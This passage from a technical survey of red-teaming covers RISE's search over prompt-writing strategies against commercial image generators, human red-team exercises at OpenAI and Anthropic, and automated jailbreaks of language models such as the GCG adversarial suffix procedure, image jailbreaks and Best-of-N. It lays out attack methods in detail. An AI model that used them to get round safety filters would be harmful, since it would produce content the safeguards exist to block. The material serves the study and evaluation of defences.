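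Training with Gemini's scores helped these methods on a test system with loose moderation, where the success rate rose from 0% to 13% of pictures for curiosity-driven red teaming and from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI. Both fell to 0% when the researchers tightened the moderation and left the image generator unchanged. Training directly against the strict version didn't work either, since 1,550 requests produced only three flagged pictures for FGPI to learn from.

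### RISE's search over strategies

RISE searches for strategies, which are general written instructions for turning a description of a scene into prompts.

1. A language model writes varied strategies, starting from a short generic one. The model is a version of Qwen3-32B whose refusals someone has removed.
2. The same model follows each strategy to write prompts for three to five scenes. The target makes three pictures from each prompt, and Gemini scores them.
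3. Each prompt keeps the score of its best picture, and each strategy gets the average of its three best prompts. A rare success therefore counts for more than a long run of refusals.
4. The model revises the better strategies after reading their scores and Gemini's reasons. Sixteen groups of strategies develop separately and occasionally exchange members.
5. After 2,500 requests to the target, the program freezes the five best strategies. It spends another 1,500 requests on new prompts, mostly from the strategies that keep working.

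A strategy is easier to evaluate than a prompt because its score draws on many prompts, while a single prompt's score draws on only three pictures. On a local test system, success fell from 3.67% to 0.9% when the same search evolved prompts directly instead of strategies. Human knowledge also mattered, since success fell to 0.3% when the researchers replaced the opening strategy with a bare instruction and removed their guidelines for revising strategies.

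The table shows the results for nudity. A prompt counts as successful if at least one of its three pictures does.

| Generator | Stage | Flagged by Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| DALL·E 3 | Frozen strategies | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Frozen strategies | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2.3% | 1.5% |
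| GPT-Image-2 | Frozen strategies | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The headline figure of "up to 13%" covers only nudity from DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three generators. For other categories, the researchers mostly multiplied the rate at which Gemini flagged violations by its precision on a labelled sample, which corrects for false alarms but not for violations that Gemini missed. Some estimates were much higher, such as 47% for self-injury on Nano Banana 2 and 31% for hate on GPT-Image-2.

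Earlier methods did far worse on the same commercial generators. SneakyPrompt and two other rewording methods succeeded with 92–100% of prompts on open models but had no confirmed successes on DALL·E 3. DREAM's designers had released 2,048 prompts. Gemini flagged results from 0.8% of them on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. ART had no confirmed successes on the strict local test system.

The comparison favours RISE in some ways, because RISE used thousands of requests to adapt to each target, while the DREAM prompts had been optimised for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kharlapenko and colleagues also had to rebuild FGPI and JANUS from their descriptions, without the original code or starting prompts. The near-zero results are good evidence that old prompts and attackers trained on weak targets don't carry over to these products, but weaker evidence about what a method such as DREAM could do if trained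 against DALL·E 3 with a good judge. A security company has a commercial interest in such findings, so independent labels for the same pictures would make the result more convincing.

### What counts as an attempt

If each picture has a 5% chance of being a violation and a study counts a prompt as successful when any of three pictures is one, the success rate per prompt is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

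With ART's five pictures per prompt it would be 23%. The generator is equally safe in each case.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but some prompts work nearly every time and others never do. If 5% of prompts always work and the rest always fail, the rate per prompt stays at 5% however many pictures the tester makes. FGPI's results show this kind of clustering. Each of its 75 prompts had five rewrites, and 2.9% of the pictures succeeded. If the tries were independent, about 14% of prompts would have had at least one success, but only 6.7% did. A reader therefore can't convert between the rate per picture and the rate per prompt without seeing the results for each prompt.

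The choice of which prompts to count matters as much. In ART's tests of an earlier method called Groot, the success rate for sexual content was 100% of safe prompts but 6% of all prompts. Only two of Groot's 33 prompts passed the text detectors, and both worked. The 6% is more useful to a tester who has to pay for every prompt, since the 100% is based on only two prompts.

### Which comparisons hold up

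As with the white-box attacks, success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. Prompting4Debugging had a 67% success rate against ESD in its designers' tests but 41.5% in the AutoPrompt tests, partly because the latter rejected any prompt containing a word on a blocklist. SneakyPrompt had a 100% success rate on one protected version of Stable Diffusion, but 4.6% in GenBreak's tests of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three filters.

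Comparisons within one study are more reliable if every method is tested with the same target, judge and number of attempts. AdvPIE had the highest success rate of four methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large under all three automatic judges, and did best with the human raters. Its lead over the other three is therefore more trustworthy than any of its individual rates, which ran from 1.7% to 58%.

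Even a fair ranking of attack methods may apply to only one kind of defence. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* reports that FLIRT beat SneakyPrompt by 35% to 29% against a filter that matched words, but SneakyPrompt won by 43% to 30% against a filter that classified the whole text. The judge can also give one method an advantage. In GenBreak's tests on Leonardo.Ai, GenBreak scored 70% for nudity and ART scored 6%, but GenBreak had trained on the judge's scores and ART had not. The gap is so large that it is probably real.

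### Low success rates on commercial systems

A low rate shows that one search, with a limited number of requests, seldom succeeded against one version of a product, but it can still be enough for an attacker. At GPT-Image-2's confirmed rate of 3.3%, someone who sent 100 such prompts, with three pictures each, would have about a 96% chance of at least one success if the prompts were independent. The success rate doesn't reflect the possibility that the service might suspend the account first.

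A measured success rate of zero does not mean the true rate is zero. If none of $n$ independent tests succeeds, the true rate for tests of that kind is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. SneakyPrompt's failure with about 200 prompts on DALL·E 3 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. This limit applies only to prompts like SneakyPrompt's. Other attacks can succeed more often, as RISE did on the same generator, with a rate of 13%.

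Low success rates can also come from settings that make a product less useful. A generator that refused every request would score 0%, so a success rate is more informative when reported with the share of harmless requests that the service refuses. The 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 applies only to its default moderation setting, and the model also has a much more permissive one. Companies also change their filters without notice. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that prompts that had once worked for people often no longer did, so a rate measured one month may be wrong the next.

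## Exercises with human testers

Human testers can notice kinds of harm that nobody has built a detector for. For example, people testing the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* and explain how the company runs exercises with outside testers.

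### How an exercise is run

1. The company decides what to test. For each topic, it asks who might cause harm, to whom and how.
2. It recruits testers who suit the topics. For GPT-4, OpenAI's priorities included natural science and cybersecurity. For DALL·E 3, experience with misleading pictures and stereotypes mattered more.
3. It chooses which version of the model they will test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but some findings will no longer apply to the finished product. Testing the released product covers every safeguard, but by then the public is using it too.
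4. It gives the testers instructions and a way to use the model. Instructions are open-ended if the aim is to discover new risks, and name particular topics if the aim is to check known ones.
5. The testers record each prompt and output, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why.
6. Company staff decide which outputs violate its policies. If no policy covers an output, they may write a new one.
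7. Developers add or strengthen safeguards.
8. They build an automated test from the testers' prompts and rerun it on later versions.

### OpenAI's image generators

OpenAI has used outside testers since DALL·E 2, in 2022. The testers got past that model's defences against sexual pictures with "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the forbidden subject. An example for violent pictures is describing blood as a red liquid. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release, but according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the same method worked on early versions of DALL·E 3.

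Testers examined DALL·E 3 for risks involving weapons, misinformation, sexual content and social bias, in ChatGPT and through the API. OpenAI wrote that the exercise was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment" of the risks. Afterwards, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and checked whether ChatGPT refused them or made them safe before passing them to DALL·E 3. For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) turned thousands of conversations from human testers into an automated test, which also measured how often the system refused requests unnecessarily.

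The two newest system cards report mainly automated tests. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), prompts written to break the rules produced 3,112 pictures, and an automated grader judged 685 of them (22%) to be violations. The filters caught 658 of these and missed 27 (0.9% of all the pictures). A bioweapons expert also examined some of the model's pictures and found a few accurate enough that they could help a novice make dangerous substances.

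On a newer set of such prompts, OpenAI found that the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models let through violations 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences were not statistically significant. Neither card describes an exercise in which people attacked the image generator by hand, though OpenAI may have run one without reporting it.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the attacks from one of its early exercises in full. In that exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make an AI assistant say offensive or harmful things. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and gave Anthropic data for training a model that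 scores how harmless a reply is. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four types:

- a plain language model, which saw one sample conversation;
- a prompted model, which saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that the scoring model rated least harmful;
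- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to get high ratings from the scoring model.

In the scoring model's ratings, only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. RLHF trains a model to raise this same score, so the trend is weaker evidence of safety than if the workers' ratings had shown it too.

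Rejection sampling gave the best protection, though often by making the assistant evasive. The 14 examples did not make the models significantly harder to attack, although Anthropic had earlier found that they reduced harmful output on a fixed set of prompts. A safeguard can therefore do well on a benchmark and still fail to stop people trying to get around it.

Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. This is similar to labellers' agreement about nudity in the tests of commercial image generators.

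About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attacks. Workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one sentence and filling in different groups and letters. No one tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that are missing from the published data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character.

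### Prompts that look safe

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public competition to find prompts that look safe but produce unsafe pictures. In the first round, from July to October 2023, participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They could submit a harmful picture with a note on their method, the type of harm and any group it targeted. Five professional raters checked each submission, which earned 0.2 points for every rater who found the prompt safe and the picture unsafe.

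214 people tried about 12,000 prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pictures. Some used visual synonyms or words with a double meaning. Others asked for a scene without something, because the generators often drew it anyway. For half of the submissions, participants said they had used no particular attack, so ordinary users could plausibly have written the same prompts.

The competition intended the prompts to look safe, but for nearly half of the submissions, fewer than three of the five raters called the prompt safe. Automatic text classifiers passed 69% of those prompts, and 87% of the ones they passed had produced an unsafe picture. The raters judged the prompt and picture together, so a bad picture may have made them more suspicious of the prompt. The image classifiers did better, missing 14% of the pictures that the raters considered unsafe.

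Raters and participants agreed about sexual pictures but not about stereotypes. Participants reported sexual content in 821 submissions, and at least three raters saw it in 769. They reported stereotypes in 407, but at least three raters saw them in only 3. Quaye and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in background and experience, and suspect that their 14 raters were less varied than the participants. A majority vote could therefore dismiss a real harm that most raters don't recognise.

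The 2023 hacker convention DEF CON 31 hosted what its organisers called the largest public red-teaming exercise for generative AI up to that time. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, report that each participant could complete only one task. Crowdworkers and convention visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. With so little time, people mostly test for harms that are easy to produce, which can leave harder ones untested.

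### How instructions change what testers find

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to make the AI "behave badly" without defining harm. Other organisations name one risk and list exactly what counts as a violation.

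One study measured the effect of changing the instructions given to testers. It took the instructions from five real human exercises, including Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite each one to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy, at three levels of detail. For each of the resulting 45 versions, another copy of the same model followed the instructions to write 100 attacks, refined them automatically and tried them on five language models. A judge model scored the 20,812 usable results from 22,500 attempts.

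| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with a definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

They also estimated that the odds of success typically vary by a factor of 1.24 with the type of harm and 1.31 with the target model. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The type of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model, though neither effect was very large.

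All the attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. The results for examples and definitions are also less certain than the rest of the table, because each of the five original texts either had these features or didn't, and other differences between the texts could explain the results. The researchers varied the level of detail directly, and its effect depended on the harm. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. Against one of the targets, GLM-5.2, naming a specific and serious physical harm reduced the attackers' success rate from 13.9% to 5.3%, apparently because the model detected the danger and refused.

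An exercise may find few harms of one kind because its instructions directed testers to look for others. Readers therefore need the instructions, or at least a description of them, to interpret the results.

### The "security theater" criticism

The 2024 review by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asks in its subtitle whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre means precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. The review covers six exercises: DEF CON's and those on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude. It makes three main complaints:

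- The aims were often vague. Many organisers asked testers to find anything "harmful" and hoped that a varied group would cover many risks, but some testers kept returning to the same easy ones.
- Organisers disclosed little. Only three of the six published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one published all its attacks. None gave the full cost.
- The follow-up was unclear. All six exercises found problems, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed them. None of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model.

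Feffer and colleagues see value in red teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seem to have missed. But they object to treating it as an answer to every safety concern. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what level of risk would be acceptable and who is responsible for the repairs.

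The lack of cancelled releases is weak evidence that the exercises made no difference, because developers can fix a problem and then release the model. The six cases also came from public reports, and a company that abandoned a model after testing might never publish a report. The complaint about disclosure is stronger because it concerns what the public can check.

Ahmad and colleagues cite this review and accept much of it. They agree that red teaming is "not a panacea" and add that its findings go out of date as products change. They also say it needs outside standards for how much risk is acceptable, and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find. They defend the practice by noting that independent experts make the results more credible, and that automated tests built from the findings let a company check its repairs repeatedly. They justify some secrecy by saying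 that publishing a working attack could help people misuse the model.

Their reply answers the complaint about follow-up better than the one about disclosure. The DALL·E 3 tests show that OpenAI acted on what its testers found. But the company chose the topics, decided what counted as a violation and selected the examples to publish, so outsiders have to trust its account of what it left out.

### People compared with automated search

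Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, combined people's skill at inventing new kinds of attack with programs' ability to produce many variations. They had four language models write variations on 1,000 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, using seven methods that the human participants had used. The resulting 27,650 prompts mentioned 535 different places, compared with 58 in the originals. Some of this increase was to be expected, because one of the methods was to swap place names and the new set was about 28 times as large.

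The new prompts worked about as often as the human ones. Detectors flagged 12% to 36% of the pictures, depending on the detector. These rates are only rough, because one of the detectors was NudeNet, which missed most of the violations in later tests of commercial generators. RISE's automated search also depended on human-written guidelines.

Human testing is expensive to repeat. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, 38,961 attacks would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages, excluding staff time. Experts cost more, but only they can judge some outputs. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to recognise working instructions for making a drug. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable.

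The work can also harm the people who do it. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm, especially to testers from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. In an optional survey sent after ten tasks, Anthropic's reviewers mostly reported enjoying the work, but people who found it upsetting may have stopped before then. Automation reduces exposure to upsetting material but doesn't end it, since somebody still has to check the outputs. The researchers in the 2026 instruction study read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm that their automated attacks had produced.

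### Why an exercise can't give a failure rate for normal use

One successful attack proves that a failure exists, which may be reason enough to act if the harm is serious. It doesn't tell the developer how often users will meet that failure. Write $r(q)$ for the chance that prompt $q$ produces a violation, $p_{\text{use}}(q)$ for the share of ordinary requests that consist of that prompt, and $p_{\text{test}}(q)$ for its share of the testers' prompts. The two failure rates are

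$$R_{\text{use}} = \sum_q p_{\text{use}}(q)\, r(q), \qquad R_{\text{test}} = \sum_q p_{\text{test}}(q)\, r(q)$$

Testers deliberately look for prompts with a high $r(q)$, and the exercise provides no information about $p_{\text{use}}(q)$. Suppose half of the prompts of some kind succeed. If ordinary users send such a prompt once in 100 requests, it causes one violation per 200 requests, but if they send it once in 100,000, it causes one per 200,000. The exercise would produce the same results in both cases.

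Testers' habits also affect the results. One Adversarial Nibbler participant tried about 7,161 prompts, more than half of the total, and submitted one picture for roughly every 13 prompts. The other participants, using the same generators, together submitted one for roughly every five.

Before releasing DALL·E 3, OpenAI studied normal use by examining more than 100,000 requests from a trial with a small number of early users. It found public figures in fewer than 2.6% of the pictures. Early users may not resemble the public, but the trial revealed a weakness in OpenAI's detector for sexual pictures that red-team data had hidden. OpenAI measured the detector by how often it scored a random sexual picture above a random clean one. On a test set labelled as red-team data, the first version did so 98.4% of the time. On pictures from the trial, the figure was only 63.7%, not far above the 50%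 expected from guessing. Adjusting the training settings raised the trial figure to 73.9%, and better training data then raised it to 85.1%, while the red-team figure barely changed.

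## Automated attacks on language models, and what they took from image classifiers

In the year that Anthropic published its crowdworkers' attacks, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model write half a million test questions. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

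1. A language model (here also Gopher) writes a question.
2. The chatbot answers it.
3. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive dialogue, scores the answer.

At first the question writer got only a short request for a list of questions to ask someone. Even so, 3.7% of the chatbot's answers were offensive, which made 18,444 failures. Showing the writer earlier questions that had worked raised the rate, and so did fine-tuning it on them. Reinforcement learning raised it most. If $r(q)$ is a score that rises with the offensiveness of the answer to question $q$, the training maximises

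$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{q \sim p_\theta}\left[r(q)\right] - \alpha\,\text{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the writer $p_\theta$ has moved from its starting version $p_0$, and is meant to stop it from repeating one successful question. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, over 40% of answers were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers. The human testers' questions were more often offensive themselves (36%, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning versions), so people and programs found partly different failures.

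Later methods reward variety directly. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) adds a reward for prompts that differ from others in the same batch. It also has the red team study the target's outputs and define harm before the search starts, because a ready-made classifier may not suit the product. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewards novelty, and reports that none of its human participants got an answer with a toxicity score above 0.5. But the method's successes need checking, because in one published example with a score of 0.97, the chatbot had declined to answer a garbled question and explained why. Kharlapenko and colleagues found the same weakness in the method's attacks on image generators.

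### Attacks as searches

Lin and colleagues describe all such methods as "searchers" with three parts. The state space is what the program may change, either a whole prompt or a suffix added to a request. The search goal can be direct, meaning a harmful answer as scored by a judge, or a proxy, meaning something easier to measure that tends to lead to a harmful answer. The search operation is how the program gets from one attempt to the next.

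Two methods from 2023, PAIR and TAP, have a language model rewrite a request based on earlier attempts. TAP also explores several lines of revision as a tree, so one poor rewrite doesn't end the search. Another method, AutoDAN-GA, recombines jailbreaks that people have already written.

| Method | State space | Goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Prompts | Offensive answer, scored by a classifier | Reinforcement learning |
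| PAIR | Prompts | Harmful answer, scored by a language model | Rewriting |
| TAP | Prompts | Harmful answer, scored by a language model | Rewriting along a tree |
| AutoDAN-GA | Prompts built from known jailbreaks | Proxy: disguise the request | Genetic algorithm and rewriting |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | Suffixes | Proxy: an agreeable opening to the answer | Token swaps guided by gradients |

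The parts of the scheme are interchangeable. For example, one later attack keeps greedy coordinate gradient's token swaps but adds readability to the goal. The scheme also helps show where a method is likely to go wrong. A direct goal inherits the judge's mistakes, while an attack can reach a proxy goal without causing any harm. Lin and colleagues think automated searches search more widely than people do but produce less varied attacks.

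### Why text resisted gradients

Researchers who wanted to use gradients on text couldn't change a token by a small amount, an obstacle that attackers of image generators also faced. They also couldn't check every possibility, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two existing gradient attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot that its developers had fine-tuned to avoid toxic answers. Each attack could change 30 tokens to try to make Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better one, ARCA, succeeded at most 8% of the time.

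To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built problems with known solutions. They ran huge numbers of token sequences through GPT-2, a small older model, and noted cases in which some sequence produced a very unlikely next token. They then tested whether the attacks could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of these problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The attacks were therefore too weak to show whether Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would break such models, and one appeared the following month.

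### Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the harmful request $q$ as it is and search for a suffix $s$ to put after it. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), minimises

$$L(s) = -\log p\left(y^* \,|\, q, s\right)$$

where $y^*$ is a target phrase, which plays the part of the target label in an attack on a classifier.

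1. Choose the target phrase. It is an agreeable opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the subject.
2. Start with a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. This estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token took the position. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
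4. Pick 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, run the model on each, and measure the true loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss and go back to step 3. Do this 500 times.

The target phrase covers only the start of the answer because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The phrase also repeats the request, because a suffix optimized only to produce "Sure" might change the subject of the prompt.

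Step 4 is needed because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. Finding one suffix takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 runs of the model, plus the gradient calculations, all on the attacker's own copy. PGD needs one gradient calculation per step and changes every pixel at once, while GCG changes only one token per step.

AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position in advance at each step, while GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix. This difference had a large effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where a GCG suffix made for 25 requests worked on 84% of new requests, compared with 35% for an AutoPrompt suffix.

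To make a suffix that transfers, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests across several open models, similar to the averaging over viewpoints used to design the 3D-printed turtle. They then tested the resulting suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests.

| Target | No attack | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
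| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker had four tries per request. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers each time and counted a success if any of them complied. The rates on OpenAI's models may be high because the attack used Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

### How the suffixes have fared

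In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer among 13 open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4, which OpenAI might have patched by then. Among the open models, suffixes often transferred to those that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, but rarely to those trained on preferences between answers, including RLHF models. For three of the preference-trained models, the average gain from the suffixes was zero.

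Attacks could fail even on the model they were optimised against. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for the 7B version. Meade's team used more varied requests and a safety classifier to judge the answers, which may account for some of the gap.

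The choice of judge makes a large difference in other tests too. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same attacks twice, once by looking for refusal phrases and once by asking GPT-4o whether the answer was harmful.

| Target | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
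| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not used | 4.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better. Three models are too few to establish this, because they also differ in age, developer and safety training. The attack was also much weaker than the original: it used 200 steps of 100 candidates, or 20,000 model runs instead of 256,000. On requests for harmful code, the success rate against GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%, so the 4.0% isn't an upper limit even for this weakened attack.

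*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a suffix optimised on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made them answer agreeably but off topic, about Marvel characters or fitness. The choice of target phrase was meant to prevent this. The answers averaged below 0.05 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while the same procedure reached 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B.

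Optimising a suffix for longer doesn't reliably make it transfer better. Zou and colleagues saw transfer to commercial models rise during the first half of a run and then decline, as the suffix became too specialised to the models it was built on. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern when suffixes were reused on other requests to the same model, Mistral-7B. Suffixes that ended with a high loss, which count as failures under GCG, worked on 71% of other requests, compared with 46% for low-loss suffixes.

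Other researchers have returned to continuous optimisation. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, give each position in the suffix a probability for every token and update all of them together:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{x \odot e^{-\eta \nabla L(x)}}{\text{sum of the numerator}}$$

Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5, their gradients are 1 and −1, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The update gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The probabilities always add to one, so the method doesn't need a separate projection step. After each update, the program takes the most likely token at every position and records the best suffix of actual tokens found so far. Biswas and colleagues report higher success rates than GCG on five open models.

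### Models that read images

Many language models also accept images, which give an attacker continuous values to adjust. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the image into vectors, and a connector converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens. An attacker who has the weights can therefore follow the gradient from the words of the answer back to the pixels.

Carlini and colleagues did this with ordinary PGD. They started from random images, set no meaningful limit on the change, and ran up to 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with a toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four versions of the three open systems they tested. Two of these systems used Vicuna, the chatbot that had resisted the text attacks. The change needed varied with the design, and LLaVA needed about a third as much as Mini GPT-4.

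*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi et al., 2023) attacked such models in the same way. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) attributes the weakness partly to the high dimension of image inputs. Attackers don't always need full access to the model. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) broke several models with harmless-looking pictures made using only the image encoder, much as Ring-A-Bell used only a text encoder.

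An attack on a commercial model would usually depend on transfer from another model, which is much less reliable for image jailbreaks than for attacks on classifiers. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model and worked for many different requests, but it had almost no effect on other models, even when they shared an image encoder or language model with the first. Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the image jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

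Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which transfer does occur. They tested models that started from identical weights and differed only in extra training data. A picture made for one raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. A picture made to attack eight models closely related to a target worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack, unless the target's connector had first received its own stage of training. They claim only that a serious effort mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, not that such jailbreaks are impossible.

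Pictures that cause misperception transfer much better than pictures meant to jailbreak a model. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which pictures made to fool Google's Bard were shown to OpenAI's o1-v, a reasoning model. They fooled it 46% of the time, and 39% when it reasoned at the greatest length tested. These attacks only had to make the model misidentify what was in the picture, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a long answer of a particular kind. Jailbreaks are in that way similar to the targeted attacks that transferred poorly between classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues offer no firm explanation, but this difference in goals probably accounts for part of the difference in transfer.

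### Best-of-N: many random attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that makes a random variation of a harmful request, sends it, has a model grade the answer, and repeats until a variation succeeds or it has made $N$ attempts. The method uses neither gradients nor an attacker that learns. For text, the program scrambles and alters characters and changes capitals at random. For pictures, it displays the request in varying fonts, colours and positions. For speech, it changes the speed, pitch and background noise.

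"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 harmful requests, and every apparent success was checked by hand. With 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, the text attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models of 2024. Asking once without changes had worked on 0.6% of requests for Claude and none for Gemini. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, the image attack succeeded on 56% of requests for GPT-4o, and the speech attack succeeded on 71% for its voice version. Running 100 text attempts per request against GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

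Success grew steadily with the number of attempts, roughly as

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, which implies that $b$ is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then roughly halves $-\log(\text{ASR})$.

This is much slower than the growth for identical, independent chances. If every request had the same chance per attempt, 41% after 100 attempts would mean over 99% after 1,000. The requests must therefore differ in difficulty. If $p_b$ is the chance that one attempt at request $b$ succeeds, the overall rate is the average

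$$\text{ASR}(N) = \left\langle 1 - (1-p_b)^N \right\rangle_b$$

The easy requests give way early, and later attempts go on the hard ones.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 text attempts and predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though the predictions were too low for the most vulnerable models. Biroli (2026) offers a possible reason in *Escaping Alignment*. If the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the exponent rises slowly with $N$, so the share of unbroken requests shrinks faster than a power law with a fixed exponent predicts. Biroli's model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted results at 10,000. The tests used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added noise to the model's internal version of the prompt, so they don't show whether this explanation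 holds for commercial products.

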